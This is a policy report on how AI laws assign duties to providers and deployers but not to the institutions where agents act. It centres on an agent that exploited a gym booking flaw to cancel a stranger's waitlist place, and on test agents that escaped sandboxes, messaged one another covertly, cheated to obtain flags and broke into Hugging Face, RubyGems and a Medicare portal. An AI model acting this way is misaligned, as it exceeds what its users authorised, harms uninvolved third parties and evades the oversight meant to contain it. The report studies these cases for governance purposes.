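# The Gap Between Provider-Level AI Rules and Harms from Individual Agent Actions

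## What an agent action is and who the parties are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking steps itself, using tools such as a browser, an account or a payment method. Most AI laws place their duties on the company that supplies a model or system and on the organisation that deploys it. However, an agent can cause harm with a single action inside an institution that neither supplied nor deployed it, and few of those duties apply to the action itself.

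Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes one such act, which took place at an Australian gym in April 2026. A man asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes for him months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it used a second flaw to remove a stranger from the list. Very little was at stake, but the case involves nearly every party that matters to the larger question, and reporters published some of the agent's messages.

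### The fitness-class case, step by step

The user is the person who gives the agent its task, in this case Andrew Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. Bird wrote in a blog post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, that popular classes filled up fast and that he had tired of refreshing the page. So he gave a bot permission to act for him inside the gym's system. Tidy (2026) reports in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* that Bird talked to the bot through WhatsApp and had already used it for his email, his calendar and restaurant bookings.

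The model Claude Opus 4.6 produced the plan, so Anthropic is the model provider. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the general sequence, in which a person sets an open-ended goal and the agent plans how to reach it, then carries out the plan by calling on outside tools, with limited human oversight. At the gym, the plan soon diverged from what an ordinary customer would do. The agent discovered that the booking software would accept reservations for classes that were not yet supposed to be open.

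A model only produces text, and other software must turn that text into a request to somebody's computer. In this case that software was OpenClaw, an open-source program developed by Peter Steinberger that connects a model to websites, calendars and payment services. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* stresses that OpenClaw is not an Anthropic product and works with whichever model its user selects. Steinberger is therefore the closest to a system provider. The tool call that caused the harm was a request named "cancelReservation", which OpenClaw sent to the booking software's API, the interface through which other programs give it instructions.

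The request took effect at once. Bird had been fourth on the waiting list, and the agent told him that he was now third, saying, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". He told it to undo the change, but it could not. The Next Web reports that the API blocked attempts to make a reservation or join a waiting list on another member's behalf, but not attempts to cancel, so the agent had no way to put the person it had removed back on the list.

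That stranger is the person harmed, and appears in the published record only as a user ID. The agent told Bird that the member would have to rejoin at the back of the list, but nobody appears to have told the member anything. Bird then had the agent write to the gym's software supplier to disclose the flaw.

Accounts differ on whether the agent cancelled the booking before or after Bird asked to move up, which bears on who chose the act. Axios and several other outlets put the cancellation after his request. The Next Web, retelling the original report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, puts it before, as part of the agent's own testing. The security researcher Florian Roth, quoted in The Next Web, argued that Bird had in effect asked for the breach, because no legitimate feature could have moved him to first place. Roth's argument is much weaker if the agent had already cancelled the booking.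 In either sequence, Bird did not tell the agent to remove anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, likewise described a result that the user had not explicitly approved (ASD, 2026).

The evidence comes almost entirely from Bird and his agent's messages. The software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports considerable public doubt about the story from Bird, who sells AI products. A later experiment, discussed below, makes the story more believable but does not confirm it.

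### What counts as an action

In this report, an action is one step by an agent that changes something outside it, such as a login, an order, a payment, a deletion or a submitted form. Reading the class timetable was not an action, and neither was the attempt to restore the stranger's place, because the software refused it and nothing changed. The cancellation was an action even though the agent called it a test, because an agent on a live system cannot test whether it can cancel a stranger's booking without cancelling it.

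This is the difference between an agent and a chatbot that only answers. A wrong answer causes harm when a person believes it or acts on it, so that person has a chance to stop. Bird had no such chance because he learned of the cancellation from a message sent after it had gone through.

Agents that book travel, read email or schedule appointments had become "more mainstream" by September 2026, according to *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026). Most people had still never used one, according to a WIRED article that The Next Web cited in August.

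### Who the parties are

A provider develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market, or into service, under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as a bank does when it runs an agent to answer its customers. The gym case has two possible providers, Anthropic for the model and Steinberger for the software around it. Whether it has a deployer depends on the definition. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Bird as the deployer. The EU's AI Act excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes from its definition of deployer, and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows the Act in sorting 9,001 such incidents by the organisations responsible. Under that rule, Bird is only a user. If his employer had set up the same bot to book classes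 for its staff, the employer would have been a deployer, though the stranger would still have lost the place.

An outside institution is an organisation that neither provided nor deployed an agent, but in whose systems or procedures the agent acts. Here the outside institutions are the gym and the company that supplies its booking software. Existing vocabularies do not fully describe their role. The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic and Steinberger as developers and the removed member as harmed, but it gives the gym no role and lists the booking software only among the systems involved. Allmendinger and colleagues distinguish AI actors, the organisations that provide or deploy a system, from AI subjects, the people or organisations that its use affects. A gym in this position would be a subject, but that label is incomplete because the gym also offered the system in which the harm happened,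 and a check in that system would have prevented it.

Sources also differ on who might be held responsible for such an act. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer who spoke to the ABC, added the operator of the vulnerable system.

The person harmed is often none of these parties. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research on AI incidents in which the victims were frequently third parties, groups or society at large rather than the system's users. The member at the top of the waiting list had no contract with Anthropic, had perhaps never heard of OpenClaw, and could not have known that an agent was acting.

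### Four things a rule could examine

The unit of analysis is what a rule covers and attaches duties to. It can be a model, a system, a company or a single action, and the analysis of the gym case differs for each.

A rule about models would cover how Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, what the tests found and what the company did about it, without reference to any gym. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) notes that Anthropic had warned in its system card, which reports a model's test results and risks, that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky steps without asking first. In August the security firm Aikido built an imitation gym with the two reported flaws and ran OpenClaw with the same model against it ten times. The agent got round the booking limit in nine runs, five times after the user's first message, and in two runs it cancelled another (invented)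 member's reservation, although nobody had told it to exploit anything. Ten runs on one mock-up is a small sample, and Aikido had left the model's extended reasoning switched off, which it thought probably made refusals rarer.

Still, model tests are good at finding a tendency of this kind, and a provider that corrects it protects every gym at once. But a model test cannot establish whether a particular cancellation is wrong, because cancelling one's own reservation is proper.

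A rule about systems would cover the combination of the model, OpenClaw, the WhatsApp connection and the permissions Bird had granted. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology who spoke to Information Age, placed much of the problem at this level because OpenClaw gives a model tools and multi-step planning "without strong guardrails". Steinberger replied that any such software could have done the same and that the newest models from the leading laboratories would usually refuse. Both may be right, since the behaviour required a model that did not refuse and a program that allowed it. But Bird had put this system together, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 work on AI regulation, finds that when an agent links several providers' systems through tools the deployer chose, the chain as a whole has no provider.

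A company-level rule would govern a firm's conduct rather than a particular model. It could cover how the firm decides that a product is ready, whether it watches for trouble after release, and on what terms it lets other software connect. Anthropic made a decision about such connections that same April, when it cut its Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw. The Next Web attributes the decision to cost. A company-level rule could require a firm to weigh safety in such a choice, which a test of a single model could not do. Company-level rules also suit firms whose models and products change every few months. They are harder to apply when the relevant party is an open-source project or an individual at home.

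A rule about single actions would check whether the reservation belonged to the account that asked to cancel it, whether Bird had approved the cancellation, and whether anyone could reverse it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) defends this approach for consequential actions. It proposes that somebody independent of the agent should establish the real-world preconditions of an act before it goes through, and points out that human institutions have long demanded such evidence without inspecting the applicant's reasoning. The gym's software already made a crude version of this check for two of the three requests that the agent described. If it had done so for the third, the stranger would have kept the reservation, regardless of what the model tried to do.

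Checking actions one at a time can also miss a failure that comes from a series of decisions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. A check of each sale for a valid buyer and a valid payment would have passed them all. Gardhouse and colleagues nonetheless argue that rules built around discrete models or systems will probably miss risks that arise once agents work in real settings. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* leaves open which actions deserve the heavier treatment, though booking a place in a pilates queue presumably would not.

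### The problem in two parts

AI rules place duties on parties who may not see an agent's action, and they give no role to the institution that does see it.

The providers are at a distance from the agent's actions. Anthropic's model composed the cancellation, but the request went from OpenClaw to the booking software, which alone held the authoritative record of whose reservation it was. Steinberger publishes a program that other people run. Providers may also be slow to recognise what their own agents have done. Tuquero reports that when agents OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face took days to detect the attack, and OpenAI took even longer to realise that its own agents were behind it. In addition, the party with the duty may not be the one whose choices caused the failure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that most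 regulation puts its obligations on the organisation using the AI, although harm can arise from the interaction of layers that developers, providers and integrators each control only in part.

The company, which is the institution in this case, could have known exactly what happened and to whom, because the booking system received the cancellation and carried it out. But it may not have known that an agent was responsible, or that anything was wrong, until it received the email Bird had told his agent to write. AI rules that apply only to providers and deployers set out nothing for such a company to do with what it knows, and give it no right to the provider's help in finding out more.

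The institution still has obligations. It holds its members' personal data and runs a service open to the internet, so it may well have duties under data protection or security law. ASD used the case in non-binding guidance to advise organisations that develop online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. The missing check was a familiar kind of flaw, which TechRepublic matches to the risk that OWASP, a software-security foundation, ranked first in its 2023 list for APIs. But such duties concern the weakness in the software, and they would be the same if a person had typed the request.

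## How AI laws assign duties to models, systems and companies

The European Union's AI Act divides duties among the companies behind an AI product. A lawyer applying it asks, in order, whether the product is an AI system, a general-purpose AI model, or both, whether the system is high-risk, and who provided and who deployed it. The answers determine which duties each company has and when they take effect. The gym in the fitness-class case was in Australia, so suppose the same agent had removed the same stranger from a waiting list in Lisbon instead.

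### System or model

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that cancels a reservation meets this definition. The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent running on another company's model therefore involves two regulated objects, the model and the system built on it. The model's provider has one set of duties, and the system's provider and deployer have others. In the gym case, the model was Claude Opus 4.6 and the system was OpenClaw as Bird had set it up.

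Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these further duties. Gardhouse and colleagues list the four risks that the code requires every such provider to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market or on society and be able to spread at scale. The loss of one place in a pilates class falls far short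 of this threshold, although a model's general tendency to exceed its instructions might meet it.

### When a system is high-risk

Most of the Act's duties on systems apply only to high-risk ones, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that must already undergo outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices must. Its intended use may also fall within one of the eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

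Intended use means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The classification therefore depends much more on what a company says about its product beforehand than on what the product later does. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents on this basis. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. An agent that answers customers, issues refunds and changes orders usually faces only transparency and data protection rules, unless it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. A booking assistant looks much more like the customer-service agent than the hiring agent.

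A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because its provider may not specify a particular use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose treating a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not change this classification if the provider's marketing promotes the excluded uses.

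On that reading, a general-purpose assistant could be high-risk whatever task its user gave it. But the reason would be that someone might use it to screen job applicants, and it is far from clear that the resulting duties would lead its provider to consider waiting lists. The guidelines were still a consultation draft in May 2026, and even the final version would not bind the courts.

### Provider, deployer and private user

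The official definition of a provider, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes a company that has someone else build its system and markets it under its own name, even if the system is free. The definition of a deployer excludes private users such as Bird.

A company takes over the role of provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the original provider then ceases to be the provider of that particular system, but it must give the new provider the technical documentation, describe the known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The original provider does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system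 into a high-risk one.

The provider of a high-risk system has far more duties than the deployer. The provider must manage risks, govern its data, build in logging and human oversight, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, pass a conformity assessment and register the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use. Certain deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

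Very little of this applies yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out the resulting timetable:

| Rules | Who owes the duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
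| Banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Model providers | 2 August 2025 (August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Transparency to people, and marking of synthetic content | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market) |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
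| High-risk products under EU safety law | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

For most agents, the transparency rules are the main system-level duties now in force, and they protect people. Nugteren reports in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the Commission's draft guidance on these rules covers agents and treats an exchange of actions as an interaction. An agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to deal with a natural person. But OpenClaw dealt with the gym through an API, with no person at the other end, so the gym's software could have received the cancellation without that disclosure.

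### Where the outside institution drops out

Bird was booking his own fitness class, so in Lisbon there would have been no deployer, and nobody would have had the duties to follow instructions and monitor the system, even if the assistant were high-risk. This exclusion for personal use has a sensible basis, since a household cannot run a compliance programme, and it leaves the provider's duties and the ordinary law in place. But it suits agents less well than it suited earlier consumer software, because it depends on the activity. If an assistant books its owner's class and answers a client's email five minutes later, the owner is a deployer only for the email. A gym that receives a request cannot tell whether it comes from a business or a private person.

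The gym has no role of its own either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* calls the last party in the supply chain the recipient, a person or organisation that experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it. The AI Act covers affected individuals in the EU, which would include the stranger on the waiting list, and according to the European Commission's *Recital 13* page, using a system may affect people other than its deployer. But the Act has no equivalent status for a business whose software an agent has used.

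The gym's software company might count as a supplier to the agent. Agents depend on tools that neither the model provider nor the system provider made, and Gardhouse and colleagues consider the suppliers of such tools perhaps the hardest case, because they fall into none of the Act's core categories. The Act relies on contracts instead. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and a supplier of tools or services for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. It exempts suppliers that offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

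This arrangement depends on the two sides having dealt with each other. OpenClaw used the booking software's API, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software's supplier had agreed to anything. If a court did treat the company as a supplier, the company might be worse off, because the agreement is meant to help the provider comply. Article 25(4) does not require the provider to help the supplier deal with a harmful action.

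*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the Act has no conformity assessment for agents assembled from several companies' parts, and no article on how one system may delegate authority to another. The Commission's draft guidelines close part of this gap. According to the law firm Freshfields, they treat linked agents as one system if the agents have a combined purpose or if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, so a company cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting its product into pieces. Only separable components that do strictly procedural or preparatory work may stay outside that category.

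However, Nugteren observes that this does not cover agents under separate control, which may together create a risk even though no single arrangement of them serves a high-risk purpose. She cites an experiment in which two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% when they worked separately. The experiment concerned adversaries who combine models deliberately, so it is weak evidence about agents doing everyday errands. But it shows that two models can each look safe when tested alone and still be unsafe in combination.

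The institution's remaining option is a complaint under Article 85 of the Act to a national market surveillance authority, which can investigate, order corrections, take a system off the market and impose fines. The complaint must allege an infringement, but an agent can do a lot of damage without its provider breaching any duty. The institution must also work out where to send the complaint. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body, has alone supervised most systems whose model and software come from the same company. When the two come from different companies, as at the gym, a national authority generally supervises the system and the AI Office supervises the model. The AI Office takes complaints about model providers through a separate channel, but only from companies that build on the model, which the gym did not do.

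A complaint does not guarantee action either. In the European Union, the AI Office "may" use its powers after receiving one, and any fine it collects goes into the general EU budget. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the office had about 125 staff in late 2025, in six units, only some of which enforce rules on agents. They also note that the Act gives nobody a private right to sue, so a gym must seek to recover its losses under other law, such as product liability.

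### Rules built around artefacts

Gardhouse and colleagues trace many of these problems to the Act's focus on artefacts, meaning discrete models and systems. The Act assumes that a company can identify an artefact's risks before sale, that those risks stay fairly stable, and that each can be assigned to a particular party. But an agent's risks depend heavily on where it is used, which tools it can reach and what permissions it has. Giving it a new tool may increase the danger without changing anyone's legal duties.

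Anthropic repeated the office-shop experiment with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results in its own offices improved substantially, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Two offices are a tiny sample, but an assessor who had watched the system only at Anthropic would have had little warning of these failures.

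The other half of their analysis concerns what philosophers of technology call the many-hands problem, in which several parties shape an agent's conduct but none has full knowledge of the resulting risks or full responsibility for them. The Act tries to solve this by having information passed down the chain from model provider to system provider to deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why the information may never arrive: a company may keep it confidential, the company may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several companies' technologies interact. Gardhouse and colleagues add that companies lower in the chain also need the technical means to monitor or override an agent. The gym is in a worse position than any of these companies because it is outside the chain.

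Human oversight has a similar problem. Article 14 requires the designers of high-risk systems to include a way to stop them. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) objects that an agent placing orders or executing transactions may do things that nobody can undo, and may have no safe state to return to. In the gym case, a stop button would have come too late to prevent the harm.

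Nugteren discusses one proposed fix, which would automatically classify a system as high-risk once it reached a certain degree of autonomy, whatever its field of use. She favours a more graduated test that would also weigh whether the agent acts without prompting and how sensitive its tools are, because an agent that can only query a search engine is very different from one with access to a bank account. Her test would probably cover more of the relevant agents, but it would add to the duties of providers and deployers without giving the gym any new standing.

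### How far the regimes reach

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book-length preprint from October 2026, tries to quantify the mismatch. It divides an AI system's operation into eight layers, from source data through the model to the agent, its actions and the feedback that follows. It then scores six regimes on each layer. A regime scores 0 if no provision reaches the layer, 1 if a provision reaches it only indirectly or through voluntary guidance, 2 if a general duty applies, and 3 if a specific, enforceable duty targets it.

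Averaged across the six regimes, the model layer scores 2.3, the action layer 0.8 and the agent layer 0.3. Five of the regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | Model | Agent | Action | Basis of the action score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 | 0 | 1 | Stop function; deployer's general duties |
| China | 3 | 0 | 1 | Provider's liability for its service |
| US federal and state law | 2 | 0 | 1 | Controls on automated trading |
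| US NIST framework (voluntary) | 3 | 1 | 1 | Guidance on managing deployed systems |
| India's data protection law | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

The sixth is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The book finds that none of the six requires anyone to authorise individual actions. Its example is an invented medical system that orders follow-up tests without human involvement. If the AI Act applied, a deployer able to stop the system would satisfy it, and the Act would not require anyone to decide whether the system should have been allowed to order tests at all.

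Three people assigned the scores based on their own reading of the legal texts, as they acknowledge, and they invite others to recompute them. Some of their choices are open to dispute. The NIST framework gets 1 at the agent layer only for mentioning agentic use, while China gets 0 even though a Chinese governance framework also mentions agents. Scoring China the same way would raise the agent-layer average from 0.3 to 0.5. Averaging is also questionable because the scale only shows order, and an average treats the step from nothing to voluntary guidance as equal to the step from a general duty to a specific one.

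The scores also leave out much of the law on particular industries. According to the book, finance would have the fullest column of any sector, because its regulators already govern decisions no matter who or what makes them.

A more basic limitation is that the scores measure whether a law reaches an action, not whom it protects. A statute that required every deployer to log and authorise each step would earn a 3, but an outside institution such as the gym might still have no right to see the log. Even so, the main pattern would hold if many of the scores changed. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with training data and models in mind, and fewer rules apply the closer one gets to the act that does the harm.

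### Laws that start from the developer

California and New York avoid the problem of intended use by basing duties on the company that develops the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) also applies to large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues see this as a real alternative to the European approach, because a regulator does not need to guess what an agent will be used for before the heavier duties apply. However, they note that a very capable agent from a small company may escape these duties.

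In the gym case, a law of this kind would probably cover Anthropic but not OpenClaw. It would not cover Bird or the gym. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits SB 53 with reaching the model and the feedback from incidents, but not the agent or action layer.

The American alternative to laws that start with the developer has meanwhile shrunk. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI decisions in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with a version that keeps disclosure duties and drops impact assessments. A December 2025 executive order also put pressure on state AI laws in general by setting up a federal task force to challenge them in court and attaching conditions to some federal funding.

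China also starts with the provider, but its regulators intervene earlier and in more detail. Providers must file their models with the authorities and undergo assessment before release, and they must label synthetic content. China gets full marks in the book for source data, model and output, and the same low marks as the EU for agent and action. China has so far written new rules as each generation of AI arrived, and according to the book, the mention of agents in the 2025 framework is a sign that binding rules will follow.

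Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) addresses agents directly. Nugteren cites its warning that interactions between agents can create system-wide risks, with one agent's mistake spreading quickly to others. The framework describes this hazard better than most statutes do, but recognising a hazard does not by itself give the affected institution a claim against anyone.

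### The case for the existing categories

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation may oblige a company to build safeguards into its agent. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards classifying it as a systemic risk, which brings stricter duties.

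Nannini and colleagues describe the omission of the word "agent" from the law as deliberate, and there is a good argument for it, since a statute that defined today's designs would need constant rewriting. They also read the Act's existing requirements as stricter than critics tend to suppose, and think a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace cannot currently meet them. Data protection, cybersecurity, platform and sector-specific laws also apply, depending on what an agent does, so Nannini and colleagues want providers to make an inventory of its external actions.

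The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", but it is right that an agent is an AI system, and a new definition of "agent" would add little. The gym's difficulty is that it would be neither provider nor deployer, even though the Lisbon agent would fall within the Commission's definitions. The surrounding laws help more because some of them give rights to whoever suffers the harm, but they do not generally require the model's provider to help a stranger find out what happened.

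### The case for regulating the company

Defenders of company-level rules point out that only the developer can test a model before release and retrain it if something is wrong. A business using the model, such as a gym, lacks the access and expertise to do this and sees only the incidents on its own premises, whereas a developer can run thousands of trials. Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the AI Act but agree that some risks are best handled at the level of the model. Blocking prohibited content once, in the model, is more reliable than having every company that builds on it add its own overlapping safeguard.

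The European rules for the most advanced models already work this way. Under the Code of Practice, developers are expected to test a model as part of an agent, with tools and over a sequence of steps. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the release, which no outside institution could do for itself. These rules also protect institutions that have never heard of AI agents and would never file a complaint. A small gym, for example, would probably benefit more from a model that declines to cancel other people's bookings than from a legal right it cannot afford to use.

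This is a strong argument, and Aikido's mock gym supports part of it. Ten cheap runs reproduced the behaviour, so a developer could have looked for it before release. But the argument is about the model's tendencies, and the harm at the gym also depended on whose reservation it was. Testing at Anthropic could not have established that, though a more cautious model might at least have asked before acting.

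*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* stresses that developers also do not know how others will use their models. Nugteren adds that testing a model's own tendencies cannot reveal behaviour that exists only when models interact. A good rule for companies would therefore reduce the number of harmful actions without eliminating them, and institutions harmed by the rest would need information that only the companies have. The AI Act already provides for this kind of help when one company turns another's system into a high-risk one. The original provider must normally explain how the system is known to fail and open it for testing, but it has no comparable duty to an institution in whose systems the agent acts.

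## Agents that entered other organisations' computers

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that agents they were training or testing had got into other organisations' computers. In the fitness-class case, people could argue over whether the model maker, the software developer or the user was responsible for the cancellation. Here a single company had built the agent and set its task, so an institution that knew whose agent it was would have known whom to ask, but most did not know. OpenAI told Hugging Face about ten days after the break-in began, and Services Australia after twelve weeks. RubyGems did not know whose agent it was for four months, until outside researchers worked it out.

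### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, had no part in the test that led to the break-in. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent must attack a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever answered correctly, and agents stuck on those 198 caused much of the trouble.

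The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online, and some reasoned that Hugging Face might hold solutions. Between 10 and 13 July they entered its production systems by using login credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed and by exploiting flaws in the site's software.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had already obtained a flag by cheating and expected the scorer to reject it for that reason. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent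 had obtained its flag, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. It contained the attack and announced it on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind it. The programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask about the attack, apparently worried that OpenAI might be among the victims. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found the agents after a security alert about the company's own systems. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to help revoke some credentials, realised that the two events were probably connected, and told Hugging Face.

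In its technical report, OpenAI says agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. The agents also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that, besides targeting Hugging Face, agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI had so far found nothing else as severe. But its agents had already been inside the systems of two more institutions, and neither had heard from the company.

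### RubyGems, May 2026

RubyGems distributes packages of reusable code for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI has called the agents' tasks benign, and the packages they uploaded appear to be by-products of research tasks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the packages fetched publicly available meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of British councils, including Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. In June the agents also used packages to try to reach a US Securities and Exchange Commission dataset.

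The harm came from the methods the agents used. On 11 and 12 May, they submitted more than 2,000 packages and ran code on servers that produce documentation for Ruby programmers. They also tried to steal users' API keys, codes that let a program act on a person's account.

RubyGems' security team noticed at once, and one of its members publicly described a major malicious attack on 12 May. The service stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 packages. Security companies named the campaign GemStuffer but could not work out its purpose. The agents uploaded five more packages in late May and another 83 over three hours on 18 June.

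The researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx traced the packages to OpenAI and published their findings on 11 September. Their evidence was circumstantial. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as the author. The files the agents were looking for also resembled those in an earlier case, in which agents had misused abandoned wikis. OpenAI had already acknowledged that those agents were its own. After publication, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved at RubyGems.

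The known losses are four days of registrations and a great deal of staff time. Nobody has established whether the agents obtained any keys. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was more troubled by OpenAI's silence. He wrote that OpenAI either still could not recognise its own attack in its logs or had recognised it and decided not to tell RubyGems.

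OpenAI's handling of the wiki case suggests a third possibility: a company that classifies an event as model behaviour may study it carefully, and even write about it, without asking whose server it happened on. Recording the event as an unauthorised entry would require someone to identify the victim. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained that it had regarded the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend, and as similar to examples it had already published.

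### The Medicare portal, June 2026

Services Australia is the government agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In November 2026 the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) assembled a timeline from them.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare statistics site and retrieved both public and non-public material. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model reached four Australian government systems.

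This time OpenAI noticed the breach before Services Australia did. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach by the American calendar. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The government announced the breach on 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

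OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings. This explains only part of the delay. For up to 55 days, the company may not have known what its agent had done, which is a failure of monitoring. It then knew for at least 29 days but did not tell the agency, and better monitoring would not have shortened that period. Services Australia then added to the delay.

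The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. However, this was OpenAI's own assessment, and the agency received it almost three months late.

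### Three companies and Google's Gemini

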